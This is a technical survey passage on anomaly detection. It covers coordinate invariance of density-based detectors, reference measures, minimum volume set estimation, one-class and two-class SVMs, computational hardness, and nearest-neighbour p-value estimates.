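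Le Lan and Dinh conclude that even a perfect density model is not enough for anomaly detection, so the known failures of density models on images need not come from estimation error alone. In their example, nearly all of a set of artificial pixels are close to black and spread over a cube of colours ten units wide. About one in a thousand is white, but the white pixels fill a cube only one unit wide, so their density equals that of the black ones. About one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, with a tenth of that density. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as the anomalies, but the grey pixels have the lowest exact density, even though they are hard to tell from black.

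In two or more dimensions, the invariance principle counts against every detector built from f0 alone, not only those that use density. The third construction leaves no useful rule, because a re-encoding can swap any two interior points without changing the nominal distribution. A rule that depends only on that distribution must treat both points alike, so it must accept all interior points, flag them all, or flag each with the same probability. In one dimension, a rule can satisfy the principle. Flagging the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of readings gives the same result whether we record x or x⁴, although this rule accepts everything between the two humps of the earlier machine.

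### Jet masses and their logarithms

Kasieczka and colleagues tested how much a re-encoding matters when it is not designed to mislead. They used simulated particle collisions from the LHC Olympics, a data challenge. An ordinary collision in this dataset produces two jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. The anomalies come from a hypothetical heavy particle that decays into two lighter ones, with masses of 500 and 100 GeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass). Each lighter particle produces a jet.

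Physicists often replace the two jet masses, m1 and m2, with their logarithms because the masses cover a wide range. By the change-of-variables formula, this multiplies the density by m1m2. If both jets in one collision are ten times as heavy as those in another, the heavier collision's density increases by a factor of 100 relative to the lighter one's.

Kasieczka and colleagues estimated both densities with a normalizing flow, a neural network that gives an explicit density, and selected the 1 percent of ordinary collisions with the lowest density on each scale. The two selections shared only about 20 percent of their events. Unrelated selections of this size would share about 1 percent, so the two rankings were still related, but changing the scale replaced most of the events a physicist would examine.

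They also added the anomalies and compared three detectors. The normalizing flow's performance changed with the scale, and an autoencoder's changed more. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction is a sign of an anomaly. A classifier trained to separate ordinary collisions from a mixture that contained anomalies did equally well on both scales.

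A simpler example in the same paper shows how severe the effect can be. Normal readings follow the standard bell curve, and anomalies follow the same curve centred on 1. At α = 5 percent, flagging the readings with the lowest density catches 17 percent of the anomalies, while the best possible rule catches 26 percent. If we record each reading as the share of normal readings below it, the density is flat, so the low-density rule flags at random and catches 5 percent. If we record tanh(x + 2), which squeezes high readings together just below 1, the rule in practice flags only the lower tail and catches 0.4 percent. Kasieczka and colleagues also trained networks on a two-dimensional version and found the same pattern, except that the classifier trained on the mixture performed equally well in all three encodings.

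### The reference measure as a model of anomalies

Re-encoding the data does not affect that classifier, because it estimates the density ratio f1/f0. Re-encoding divides both densities by the same stretch factor, which cancels in the ratio. In the running example, anomalies that are uniform in x have density 1/(4x³) on the scale of x⁴, where the nominal density is 1/(2x²). The ratio is 1/(2x), the same as on the original scale. A detector that uses this ratio flags readings with x below 0.224 on either scale.

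The reversal therefore came from assuming, after the change of scale, that anomalies were uniform in x⁴, which replaced the reference measure μ. If we had measured the size of a set of x⁴ values by the length of the corresponding set of x values, the smallest region would have been the same. Tommei (2026), in *Dynamical uncertainty geometry for nonlinear transport*, makes this distinction for regions of probable spacecraft and asteroid orbits. Transforming the reference measure along with the coordinates preserves the regions, but substituting another measure can change which points have higher density, so Tommei requires users to declare the measure they use.

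Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) conclude in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* that a user who chooses the reference measure μ and a threshold ρ has chosen a model of the anomalies, because μ determines the density of the data relative to it. They point out that many popular density estimators, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour estimates, implicitly take μ to be uniform.

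They also prove that finding a level set is the same problem as classifying normal data against points drawn from μ. Suppose a fraction 1/(1 + ρ) of the points are normal and the rest come from μ. If g is the density of the normal data relative to μ, a point at x is normal with probability g(x)/(g(x) + ρ). This exceeds one half exactly where g(x) > ρ, so the best classifier labels the points in that level set as normal.

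The classifier's boundary is at 0.224 when μ is uniform in x and ρ = 0.447, and at 0.975 when μ is uniform in x⁴ and ρ = 0.526. The normal data are the same in both cases, and only the artificial points differ. Anyone who trains a detector against artificial anomalies chooses μ by deciding where to put them.

### Whether this answers the objection

The reply shows that density-based detection is coherent once the user has specified μ. The rule then flags the same inputs in every coordinate system and is the most powerful one against anomalies distributed as μ. But this does not refute Le Lan and Dinh's conclusion, and they recommend density ratios themselves. They object that detectors rely on an unstated assumption about anomalies, and the reply states the assumption without giving a reason to believe it. Scott and Nowak likewise treat μ as known and leave the user to supply it. The bound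 on the worst-case miss rate also needs a justification for μ, because it assumes a limit on the anomaly density relative to μ. For example, anomalies uniform in x have a density of 1 with respect to x but an unbounded density with respect to x⁴.

The reasons for choosing a particular μ must come from outside the normal data. For orbits, Tommei suggests Liouville volume, which comes from the physics of motion. For images, Le Lan and Dinh list substitutes for the uniform density, such as the nominal distribution with noise added, the distribution implied by an image compressor, or a broader collection of images that includes the nominal ones. Each substitute is a guess about what anomalies look like. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) stress that a ratio is optimal only if the guess is correct, and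 prove that every score performs no better than chance against some anomalies. For the two-dimensional Gaussian, they move each normal point to the diagonal while keeping its distance from the centre. The two measurements are then always equal, which never happens in normal data, but the disc still flags only 5 percent of these points.

Zhang and colleagues also counter that if anomalies fall only where the nominal density is zero, no re-encoding can give them a higher density than normal inputs, because zero divided by any stretch factor is still zero. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere, and that nobody knows in general whether anomalies lie outside the range of normal inputs.

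Even with noise, the objection holds only if a re-encoding stretches the scale unevenly enough to reverse the order of two points' densities. The standard bell curve is about 66 million times as high at 0 as at 6, so reversing their order would require stretching the scale more than 66 million times as much around 0 as around 6. Taking the logarithm of a quantity between 1 and 100 stretches the scale at most 100 times as much in one place as in another. For a single measurement, ordinary changes of scale therefore mainly affect borderline cases. With many measurements, the factors multiply, so a 1 percent difference in stretch for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image gives a total factor of about 19 trillion.

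The change-of-variables formula for densities does not apply to discrete inputs, since relabelling an outcome does not change its probability, but Le Lan and Dinh note that the choice of categories has an effect similar to the choice of coordinates. For example, if we count heads in ten fair tosses, 0 heads is one of the two least likely results, but if we record the exact sequence, all 1,024 results are equally likely.

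Another remedy is to score an input by how strongly it would change the fitted model. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) uses the gradient of the log-density with respect to the model's parameters. Re-encoding the input subtracts log|h′(x)| from the log-density, but this term does not depend on the parameters, so it does not change the gradient. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) builds on the same property.

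This score depends on the family of models instead. The family θx^(θ−1) includes the nominal density at θ = 2, where the gradient is 0.5 + ln x. Flagging the 5 percent of normal readings with the largest absolute gradients selects those with x below 0.224, whichever scale is used. The family 2x(1 + θ(x² − 0.5)) includes the same density at θ = 0, where the gradient is x² − 0.5, and the same rule flags readings with x below 0.158 or above 0.987. The two scores therefore flag different readings, even though both are invariant and use the correct density.

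The method of Blanchard and colleagues uses unlabelled data to replace the guess with evidence. *Novelty detection* argues that learning from normal data alone is optimal only in "extremely unlikely scenarios". This is too harsh, because the minimum volume set can be the best region even when anomalies are not exactly uniform. Amram and colleagues prefer the classifier approach for finding groups of anomalies, partly because it does not depend on coordinates. They still recommend low-density detection when no suitable comparison sample exists or when a system must judge events one at a time, provided users choose the representation carefully.

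When there is no reason to prefer one scale, Kasieczka and colleagues advise trying several. A detector can also divide its false-alarm rate among them. In the running example, allowing 2.5 percent for the scale of x and 2.5 percent for the scale of x⁴ flags both ends of the range. This combined rule catches 17.1 percent of anomalies that are uniform in x, compared with 22.4 percent for the rule that uses only the scale of x. For anomalies with density 3x², it catches 4.1 percent, compared with 1.1 percent for the x rule and 7.4 percent for the x⁴ rule.

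## Estimating the nominal region from a sample

After choosing the coordinates and the reference measure, a user still knows the nominal distribution P0 only through n examples. The user can replace P0(G) with P̂(G), the share of the examples that fall in a region G, and look for the smallest region with P̂(G) ≥ 1 − α, but only if the candidate regions are restricted. If any region is eligible, the set of n examples qualifies, because it has zero volume and P̂ = 1, and a detector that accepted only those points would flag practically every new input. Gao and colleagues note that, without limits on the shape of the region, no sample is large enough to solve the problem for every distribution, even when each example is a single measurement. Methods that work either smooth the sample or restrict the candidate regions.

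### Cutting an estimated density

The most direct form of smoothing is a kernel density estimate, which centres a small bell curve on each example and averages the n curves. The detector accepts an input if its estimated density is above a threshold, which is set so that a fraction 1 − α of the examples pass.

The estimated region depends heavily on the width of the bell curves. Very narrow curves give each example its own separate region, and very wide ones merge all the data into one. Each example also raises the estimated density at its own location, so an isolated example can pass the threshold because of its own curve. A new input adds no curve and would fail in an equally empty place, so the false-alarm rate on new inputs tends to exceed α. When selecting the width, Scott and Kolaczyk (2007), in *Nonparametric Assessment of Contamination in Multivariate Data*, avoid this problem by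 computing the density at each example from the other n − 1. They choose the width that gives the smallest regions on average across all probabilities.

This method works best with few features. Davenport and colleagues found that it did fairly well on a dataset with two features but was not competitive on four others with 5 to 20 features. The method also estimates the whole density, although the detector needs only one contour. Scores based on nearest-neighbour distances rank inputs without an explicit density estimate, and the methods below estimate the region directly.

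### The smallest candidate that holds enough of the sample

Scott and Nowak fix a class of candidate regions in advance and choose the smallest one that satisfies

P̂(G) ≥ 1 − α − φ.

This rule is called MV-ERM, after empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the classifier with the fewest errors on the training data. The tolerance φ allows for sampling error and must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, P̂(G) and P0(G) differ by at most φ for every candidate set G at once.

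Their Theorem 3 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen region Ĝ has two properties:

- its true probability P0(Ĝ) is at least 1 − α − 2φ;
- its volume is no larger than that of the smallest candidate with true probability at least 1 − α.

To prove this, suppose every candidate's share of the sample is within φ of its true probability. The smallest candidate with true probability at least 1 − α then holds at least 1 − α − φ of the sample, so it is eligible, and Ĝ can be no larger. Ĝ is also eligible, so it holds at least 1 − α − φ of the sample, and its true probability is therefore at least 1 − α − 2φ.

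For N candidates, a suitable tolerance is

φ = √[(ln N + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)].

It comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For one fixed region, the share of the sample inside it differs from the region's true probability by more than φ with probability at most 2e^(−2nφ²). Multiplying this by N bounds the probability that any of the N candidates has an error that large.

Histograms make the search easy. Divide the input space into equal cells and let the candidates be all possible unions of cells. Then:

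1. Count the examples in each cell.
2. Sort the cells from fullest to emptiest.
3. Add cells to the region in that order, and stop as soon as the region holds a share 1 − α − φ of the examples.

All cells have the same volume, so the smallest eligible region is the one with the fewest cells. We can find it by adding cells one at a time, starting with those that contain the most sample points.

In the running example, f0(x) = 2x with ten cells of width 0.1, suppose that 1,000 readings fall into the cells exactly in proportion to probability. From right to left, the counts are 190, 170, 150, 130, 110, 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. There are 2¹⁰ unions of cells, so φ is 0.073 for δ = 0.05. At α = 0.05, the region must therefore hold at least 87.7 percent of the readings. The six fullest cells hold 84 percent and the seven fullest hold 91 percent, so the algorithm returns [0.3, 1]. This region is shorter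 than [0.2, 1], the best union of cells with the required probability, but its false-alarm rate is 9 percent, above the target of 5 percent.

MV-ERM thus tends to return regions that are too small. Scott and Nowak also analyse versions that multiply the tolerance by a factor between −1 and 1. A factor of 0 gives the estimator that Polonik studied, which returns [0.2, 1] in the example, with a false-alarm rate of 4 percent. A factor of −1 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ, but it requires the region to hold a share 1 − α + φ of the sample. With 1,000 readings this share is 102.3 percent, so no region qualifies. Even the whole interval qualifies only when there are at least 2,100 readings.

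### How many examples the guarantee needs

Corollary 6 in Scott and Nowak's paper follows from the theorem and gives the sample size needed. With n examples and N candidate regions, the chance that the chosen region's probability falls more than 2ε short of the target, or that its volume is too large, is at most 2N·e^(−nε²/2). A 10-by-10 histogram has N = 2¹⁰⁰ unions of cells. If ε = 0.05 and the allowed chance of failure is δ = 0.05, about 58,000 examples are enough, and the region's probability may then fall up to 0.10 short of the target. A three-dimensional histogram with 10 bins per side has 1,000 cells and requires about 557,000 examples.

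The printed corollary is looser than necessary. Setting the tolerance φ equal to ε and solving for δ gives e^(−2nε²) instead of e^(−nε²/2), which cuts the required sample size to a quarter.

| Histogram | Cells | Examples, Corollary 6 as printed | Examples, from the tolerance formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension | 10 | 8,500 | 2,100 |
| Two dimensions | 100 | 58,000 | 14,600 |
| Three dimensions | 1,000 | 557,000 | 139,000 |
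| Four dimensions | 10,000 | 5.5 million | 1.4 million |

Even with these sample sizes, the guarantee is weak. For a target of 95 percent, a shortfall of 0.10 means the false-alarm rate could be 15 percent, three times the 5 percent the user asked for. Limiting the shortfall to 0.01 takes 100 times as many examples. The guarantee on the region's volume also applies only relative to other unions of cells, and if the cells are coarse, all of these may be much larger than the true minimum volume set.

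The class of candidates can be infinite, as with all discs in the plane. The tolerance then depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points from which the class can pick out every subset. Discs have a VC dimension of only 3, but Scott and Nowak's formula still gives a sample size of about 574,000 at ε = δ = 0.05. Much of that number comes from large constants in the inequality, which has to hold for every distribution.

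Finer cells describe the region better but need a larger tolerance. Scott and Nowak's second rule, MV-SRM, balances the two by minimising the volume plus 2φ across several resolutions. They tested it on a two-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation 0.15, centred in the unit square and truncated to the square. The target probability was 80 percent, and they ran 100 repetitions at each of nine sample sizes from 100 to 1,000,000.

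Error was measured as excess volume plus missing probability. Setting the tolerance's factor to 0, which removes the tolerance, worked better than including it in full because it spread the error between volume and probability. Without the tolerance, the average error stayed below 0.12 at every sample size. The region's outline was harder to learn. Even with a million examples, the estimated and true regions disagreed over an average area of at least 0.05, more than a fifth of the true region's area of 0.23. The rule allowed up to 40 cells per side but used no more than 14 on average.

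Histograms waste cells in the interior of the region, where nothing needs resolving. Dyadic decision trees instead cut the space in half along one coordinate at a time, and can keep cutting only near the boundary. For these trees, Scott and Nowak prove that the expected error of MV-SRM is at most a constant times

(log n / n)^(1/d),

where d ≥ 2 is the number of features. They assume that the inputs lie in the unit cube, that volume is the ordinary kind, that the density is bounded, and that the boundary of the minimum volume set is not too rough. The last condition means that, if we divide the cube into m^d equal cells, the boundary crosses at most a constant times m^(d−1) of them.

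Apart from the logarithm, no estimator can improve on this rate in the worst case under these assumptions. Halving the error takes about four times as much data with two features and about 1,000 times as much with ten. If only d′ ≥ 2 of the features affect the density, the exponent improves to 1/d′, and the method does not require specifying which features matter.

The theory is a poor guide to how large the tolerance should be. In their experiments with trees, Scott and Nowak had to multiply the penalty behind this rate by 0.01 because the full penalty was too large to give meaningful regions.

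### The one-class support vector machine

The most widely used direct method came from Schölkopf and colleagues in 2001. The one-class support vector machine (SVM) compares inputs through a kernel, usually

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2σ²)),

which is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. The kernel corresponds to a map Φ into a space of many dimensions, where k(x, x′) is the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′). In that space, the method looks for a plane that separates most of the examples from the origin:

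minimise ½‖w‖² − t + (1/(νn)) Σ ξi subject to ⟨w, Φ(xi)⟩ ≥ t − ξi and ξi ≥ 0.

The vector w gives the plane's direction, t is the threshold, and ξi is the amount by which example i falls short of it. The solution is a weighted sum of similarities, f(x) = Σ ai k(x, xi), and the detector accepts x if f(x) ≥ t.

The user sets ν, a number between 0 and 1. The weights ai add up to 1 and none can exceed 1/(νn), so at least νn examples must have a positive weight. These are the support vectors, and they lie on the boundary or outside it. Every example strictly outside has the maximum weight, so at most νn examples can be outside. With 1,000 examples and ν = 0.05, at least 50 are support vectors and at most 50 fall outside. Under mild conditions, the fraction of support vectors and the fraction of examples outside both tend to ν as n grows, so users commonly set ν = α.

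This recipe is still in use. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Detecting Structural Anomalies in European Regional Statistics* (2026) applies it as one of five methods, with ν = 0.05 and the software's default kernel width, and reports a region as anomalous if at least three methods flag it. *Decomposing one-class support vector machine into an ensemble* (2026) ranks the one-class SVM among the best methods for feature-vector data, but notes that it scales badly to large datasets.

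Controlling the share of examples outside the region does not ensure that its shape is right. In *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation*, Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort (2015) drew 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters in the plane and tried to recover the 95 percent minimum volume set with a one-class SVM. When ν was 0.05, no kernel width gave a good approximation.

Their remedy relies on a theorem of Vert and Vert. With a suitable kernel width, a version of f approaches the nominal density where that density is low and levels off at a cap where it is high. If ν is as small as α, f may follow the density only in the far tail. Thomas and colleagues therefore set ν to 0.4, so that f also follows the density around the 95 percent contour, and discard the SVM's own threshold. They train on 80 percent of the data and choose a new threshold that accepts 95 percent of the rest. Choosing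 the threshold on held-out data also corrects for overfitting. They then average the results over several random splits and select the kernel width by the area under the mass-volume curve.

On the two clusters, this version was more accurate over a wide range of kernel widths than the standard SVM was at its best width. It was still more accurate with samples of up to 10,000 points, even though Thomas and colleagues used the true region to tune the standard SVM but not their own version. The regions for different false-alarm rates are also nested, because they come from applying different thresholds to the same function f. Training separate SVMs with different values of ν does not ensure this.

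They also compared their version with a thresholded kernel density estimate, using 500 points from two clusters in two to eight dimensions. Both methods were about equally accurate in two and three dimensions, but the density estimate deteriorated much faster in higher dimensions. The comparison stopped at eight because measuring a region's volume by scattering random points becomes impractical beyond that. Selecting the kernel width requires the same measurement, so this way of tuning the SVM also suits only data with few features.

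### Training a classifier against artificial points

Steinwart and colleagues proved that finding a density level set is equivalent to classifying normal data against points drawn from μ, so training such a classifier is also a practical way to estimate the set. The artificial points are often drawn uniformly from a box around the data. Any number of them will do, as long as their total weight is ρ times that of the normal examples, where ρ is the density level.

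The same weights give a score for any detector:

(false-alarm rate + ρ × volume) / (1 + ρ),

where volume is the share of μ that the detector accepts. Held-out normal examples and fresh artificial points are enough to estimate both terms, so users can compare detectors and tune them without a single real anomaly. Minimising the score is equivalent to maximising Hartigan's criterion, probability minus a penalty on volume.

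Steinwart and colleagues used it to compare a two-class SVM of this kind with the one-class SVM, a single fitted Gaussian and a mixture of Gaussians. On two artificial datasets with ten features, one built to be nearly Gaussian and the other a mixture of two Gaussians, the matching Gaussian model performed best and the two-class SVM came second at most density levels. On a third dataset, which described 11,664 hours of network traffic from one computer by 12 features, the two-class SVM and the mixture were nearly tied, and both were much better than the other two methods at almost every level. Steinwart and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair to the one-class SVM, which was not designed around a reference measure.

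Davenport and colleagues let the user specify α instead of ρ. They train the two-class SVM with many settings, estimate both error rates by cross-validation, and keep the setting that accepts the fewest artificial points among those with an estimated false-alarm rate of at most α.

With many features, most artificial points land far from the data and do little to train the classifier. If the normal data fill half the width of the box in each of 20 dimensions, only about one uniform point in a million falls among them. Davenport and colleagues tried two remedies. Thinning draws ten times as many points as needed and repeatedly deletes one point from the closest pair, which spreads the rest evenly. Manifold sampling draws points near randomly chosen training examples, within the average distance from an example to its tenth-nearest neighbour, and then thins them. Restricting the points this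 way does not change the minimum volume set if they still evenly cover the whole range of the normal data.

The table gives results at α = 0.1, averaged over 30 random splits of each dataset. The score is the region's volume, as a share of the box, plus ten times any shortfall in its probability below 90 percent, so lower is better. The one-class column shows the best result from three sampling methods used for tuning, and the two-class column uses manifold sampling. The last two columns show how often the two-class SVM missed real anomalies, meaning members of the dataset's other class.

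| Dataset (features) | Score, one-class SVM | Score, two-class SVM | Miss rate, trained on artificial points | Miss rate, trained on real anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana (2) | 1.36 | 0.44 | 19% | 12% |
| thyroid (5) | 0.77 | 0.70 | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| breast-cancer (9) | 0.49 | 0.06 | 77% | 69% |
| heart (13) | 0.58 | 0.16 | 61% | 23% |
| ringnorm (20) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The two-class SVM scored better on four of the five datasets. Much of the gap on banana comes from a few splits where the one-class SVM accepted far too little, since the median scores were only 0.50 and 0.40.

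Smaller regions sometimes missed more anomalies. On the heart dataset, manifold sampling produced regions that filled 0.2 percent of the box, compared with 13.6 percent for plain uniform sampling, but they missed 61 percent of the real anomalies instead of 41 percent. The same happened on the breast-cancer dataset. These are the two datasets with discrete features, which Davenport and colleagues suspect manifold sampling handles badly.

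### When computing the smallest region is too hard

Even if a sample contains enough information to identify a good region, there may be no fast way to find it. For example, if the candidate regions are balls in d dimensions, the smallest ball that contains every example is easy to find. Finding the smallest ball that contains 90 percent of the examples is harder because it requires choosing which 10 percent to leave out.

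Gao and colleagues prove that finding the smallest ball that holds a required share of the sample is NP-hard, even approximately. Unless P = NP, no algorithm with a running time polynomial in the number of points n and the dimension d can always find a ball that holds this share and has a radius within a factor 1 + d^(−ε) of the smallest, for any fixed ε > 0. To prove this, they represent each node of a network as a point, with connected nodes slightly closer together than unconnected ones. Any k nodes that are all connected to one another then fit into a slightly smaller ball than k nodes that are not, so an algorithm that found the smallest ball would also find such groups, which is known to be NP-hard.

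Small errors in radius matter because the volume of a ball in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of its radius. In 100 dimensions, a ball with a 5 percent larger radius has about 130 times the volume. The simplest method tries balls centred on the examples, which can double the radius and so multiply the volume by 2^d. The best earlier algorithms guaranteed a volume within a factor of roughly e^(d/log d) of the smallest possible.

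Gao and colleagues reduce this factor to about e^(√d) by returning an ellipsoid instead of a ball, which the hardness result does not rule out. At d = 100, ignoring constants and lower-order terms, the three factors are about 10³⁰, 2.7 billion and 22,000. Increasing a ball's volume by a factor of 22,000 makes its radius only about 10 percent larger. The ellipsoid's volume is compared with that of the smallest ball that holds slightly more than the required probability. The sample size must grow in proportion to d².

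The algorithm uses the mean of the points in place of the centre of the best ball. The centre can depend on a handful of points at the edge, so it is hard to estimate when other points are outliers. But if the points vary about equally in all directions, most of them are nearly as close to the mean as to the centre. The algorithm therefore takes each group of examples inside a ball centred on some example and shrinks the directions in which the group varies most. It then finds the smallest ball around the group's new mean that holds enough examples. Undoing the shrinkage turns this ball into an ellipsoid, and the algorithm returns the smallest ellipsoid it has found.

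Finding an ellipsoid close in volume to the smallest one is harder still. If the ellipsoid may be arbitrarily flat, no polynomial-time algorithm can give a guarantee on volume unless P = NP. *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits the ratio β of the ellipsoid's longest axis to its shortest. Its algorithm finds an ellipsoid with at most about (4β)^(2γd) times the volume of the best one, where the user picks γ between 0 and 1. A smaller γ tightens this bound but can raise the false-alarm rate from α to a constant times α/γ.

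These hardness results concern the worst possible arrangement of points. Gao and colleagues show that if the points inside the smallest ball containing the required share vary about equally in every direction, a fast algorithm finds a ball whose volume is within a constant factor of the smallest, though it contains a slightly lower share of the points.

### Training data that contain anomalies

All of these methods assume that the training examples are normal, but some may be anomalies. Scott and Kolaczyk suppose that an unknown share π of the examples are anomalies distributed as μ. The density of the mixed data relative to μ is then (1 − π)f0 + π, which ranks inputs in the same order as f0. The family of minimum volume sets is therefore the same with or without the contamination, and only the probability of each set changes.

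With f0(x) = 2x, 10 percent uniform contamination changes the region that holds 95 percent of the data from [0.224, 1] to [0.187, 1]. The false-alarm rate on normal inputs falls from 5 to 3.5 percent, and power against uniform anomalies falls from 22.4 to 18.7 percent. Contamination can do more damage if the anomalies in the training data form a tight cluster, because the density there may be high enough for the detector to accept the whole cluster.

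Scott and Kolaczyk also estimate how many of the flagged examples are really anomalies. If G is the smallest minimum volume set that contains a given example, and Q(G) is the probability of G under the mixed distribution, then the share of anomalies among inputs outside G is

π(1 − μ(G)) / (1 − Q(G)).

The false discovery rate, the proportion of alarms that are false, is one minus this share. In the example, anomalies make up 37 percent of the readings below 0.187 and 69 percent of those below 0.05.

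The proportion of anomalies, π, can be estimated from the volume of the smallest minimum volume set containing each example. For uniform anomalies these volumes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while nominal examples rarely have volumes close to 1, so the density of the volumes near 1 is approximately π. The estimate fails if the nominal distribution has a uniform component, because no amount of data could distinguish that component from the anomalies.

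Scott and Kolaczyk tried their method on 1,008 ten-minute measurements of traffic at an Atlanta node of Abilene, a network linking American universities. A separate method with access to the whole network had identified 11 of the measurements as anomalous. Three of these 11 were among the six that Scott and Kolaczyk's method ranked as most suspicious, and eight had an estimated share of anomalies above roughly 0.2, the point at which the sorted values began to rise steeply.

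## Estimating p-values from nearest-neighbour distances

A detector can estimate an input's p-value without first estimating the nominal region. Since p(η) depends only on the order of the densities, any quantity that rises as the density falls can replace the density. One such quantity is the distance from the input to nearby training examples, which lie further apart where the density is low.

Hero (2006) had already used distances this way in a method called geometric entropy minimisation. As Zhao and Saligrama describe it, the method looks for the most concentrated subset of the training points, the one that the shortest tree can connect. This subset converges to the minimum volume set as the sample grows. Finding it is generally intractable, so Hero used greedy heuristics based on nearest-neighbour distances, but the optimality proof does not cover them. Zhao and Saligrama also used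 nearest-neighbour distances and gave a different proof.

### From distances to a score

Their algorithm, K-LPE (the letters stand for "localized p-value estimation"), has four steps.

1. For each training point xi, find R(xi), the distance to its K-th nearest neighbour among the other training points.
2. For the new input η, find R(η), the distance to its K-th nearest training point.
3. Compute the score, which is the share of training points with R(xi) ≥ R(η).
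4. Flag η if the score is at or below α.

Suppose the training points are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and K = 1. The distance from each point to its nearest neighbour is 1 for the first four points and 2 for the point 5.

| Input | Distance to nearest training point | Training points at least as isolated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.4 | all five | 1 |
| 6.5 | 1.5 | only the point 5 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 3 | none | 0 |

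At α = 0.05, the detector flags the input 8 and accepts 6.5. With five training points, the scores can only be multiples of 0.2, so they cannot distinguish a p-value of 0.04 from one of 0.01. Exact control of the false-alarm rate in small samples requires a separate calibration step.

Earlier detectors put a threshold on the K-th neighbour distance, R(η), itself. The K-LPE score never rises as R(η) grows, so both methods rank inputs in the same order, apart from ties, and have the same ROC curve, although Zhao and Saligrama say that their method differs by using information from the whole neighbour graph. Unlike a raw distance, a K-LPE threshold can be read as an estimated false-alarm rate, since a score of 0.2 means that an estimated one in five normal inputs is at least as isolated.

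For anomalies that are not uniformly distributed, Zhao and Saligrama modify the score by multiplying the nearest-neighbour distance by the anomaly density f1. The inequality in their printed formula should be reversed, because with a uniform f1 it would give the most normal inputs the lowest scores. The formula should also raise the distance to the power d, where d is the number of features, because the volume of a ball is proportional to the d-th power of its radius.

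### Why the score converges to the p-value

The proof starts from the number of training points within a small distance ε of a point x. Each training point falls within this distance with the same probability, q(x), so the count follows a binomial distribution.

1. Split the training data into two halves of about m points each. Measure the neighbours of η in one half and those of the training points in the other, so that the two measurements are independent.
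2. The count around x is close to m·q(x) when m is large, and q(x) is close to f0(x) times the ball's volume when ε is small and the density is smooth. If η has a higher density than x, it therefore has the higher count with a probability that tends to 1.
3. Averaged over all training points x, the probability that η has the higher count tends to P0(x : f0(x) ≤ f0(η)), which is p(η).
4. The K-th neighbour of a point lies within ε exactly when the ball of radius ε holds at least K points, so the result for counts carries over to distances.
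5. A single training point can be among the K nearest neighbours of only a limited number of others. Moving it therefore changes few of the comparisons, and the score stays close to its average.

The last step uses McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of independent inputs strays from its average when no single input has much influence. With K = c·m^(2/5), the probability that the score is more than δ from its average is at most

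2·exp(−2δ²m^(1/5) / (c²γ²)),

where γ is the number of narrow cones needed to cover every direction from a point. This proves convergence but gives no useful sample size. Even for a single feature, where γ = 2, and with c = 1, the formula asks for about 2 × 10¹⁷ examples in each half to keep the score within 0.05 of its average with probability 95 percent.

### What the proof needs

Zhao and Saligrama list among the method's advantages that it requires no smoothness or continuity of the densities. The algorithm does run on any data, but the convergence theorem has several conditions:

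- **Sample splitting.** The theorem covers the split version, whereas the basic algorithm measures all distances in the same sample.
- **Smoothness.** The second derivatives of f0 must be bounded, so that q(x) reflects the density at x.
- **A floor on the density.** Wherever f0 is positive, it must exceed some constant β > 0.
- **A suitable K.** The K in the proof is roughly m^(2/5) times f0(η), which depends on the unknown density and changes from one input to the next.

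The last condition matters least in practice. The paper's rule of thumb is to set K near n^(2/5), or about 11 for 400 examples, and its results changed little with the choice of K. *Learning Efficient Anomaly Detectors from K-NN Graphs* also carries out the splitting, repeatedly dividing the data at random, using one half to find neighbours for the other, and averaging the ranks over 20 rounds. It replaces the K-th distance with the average distance to the K nearest neighbours, which worked better in its experiments.

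The smoothness and floor assumptions conflict at the edge of the data, because a density with a positive floor has to drop abruptly to zero there. Let f0(x) = 0.5 + x between 0 and 1. The density is highest at 1, so the true p-value of 1 is 1. But half of any small ball around 1 lies outside the range and contains no points. The ball holds as many points as one in the interior where the density is 0.75, so the score tends to the probability below x = 0.25, which is about 0.16. The score therefore does not converge to the true p-value at 1, contrary to the theorem's claim of convergence at every point of the unit cube.

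With one feature, this affects only a thin strip that shrinks as the sample grows, but with 20 features, 88 percent of a unit cube's volume lies within 0.05 of a face. Root and colleagues later restated the theorem without the floor, for densities with continuous second derivatives and a bounded slope. If these conditions hold across the whole space, they rule out the abrupt drop.

### How K-LPE performed

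Zhao and Saligrama first tested K-LPE on banana, the two-feature dataset that Davenport and colleagues also used. They trained on 109 points from one class and tested on 108 more from that class and 183 from the other. With α set to 0.05, the detector flagged 6 percent of the normal test points, and with α set to 0.08 it flagged 9 percent. Each excess is one or two extra alarms, well within chance. The ROC curve changed little as K went from 2 to 12 and was consistently better than that of a one-class SVM, even though Zhao and Saligrama had used the labelled anomalies to choose the SVM's kernel width.

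A second test used two elongated Gaussian clusters as the nominal distribution and a broad Gaussian as the source of anomalies. Both densities were known, so the likelihood ratio gave the best possible ROC curve. K-LPE's curve, averaged over 15 trials with K = 6, improved as the training sample grew from 40 to 160 points, and at 160 it was very close to the ideal.

The remaining tests used three real datasets with more features. For wine (13 features), they trained the variant that counts neighbours within a fixed distance on 39 examples. For ionosphere (34 features), they trained K-LPE on 175 examples. They reported both results only as ROC curves. The third dataset, USPS, contains 256-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained on 400 images of the digit 0 and tested on 367 other zeros and 33 images of other digits. In these tests they measured distance along paths through neighbouring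 data points instead of in a straight line.

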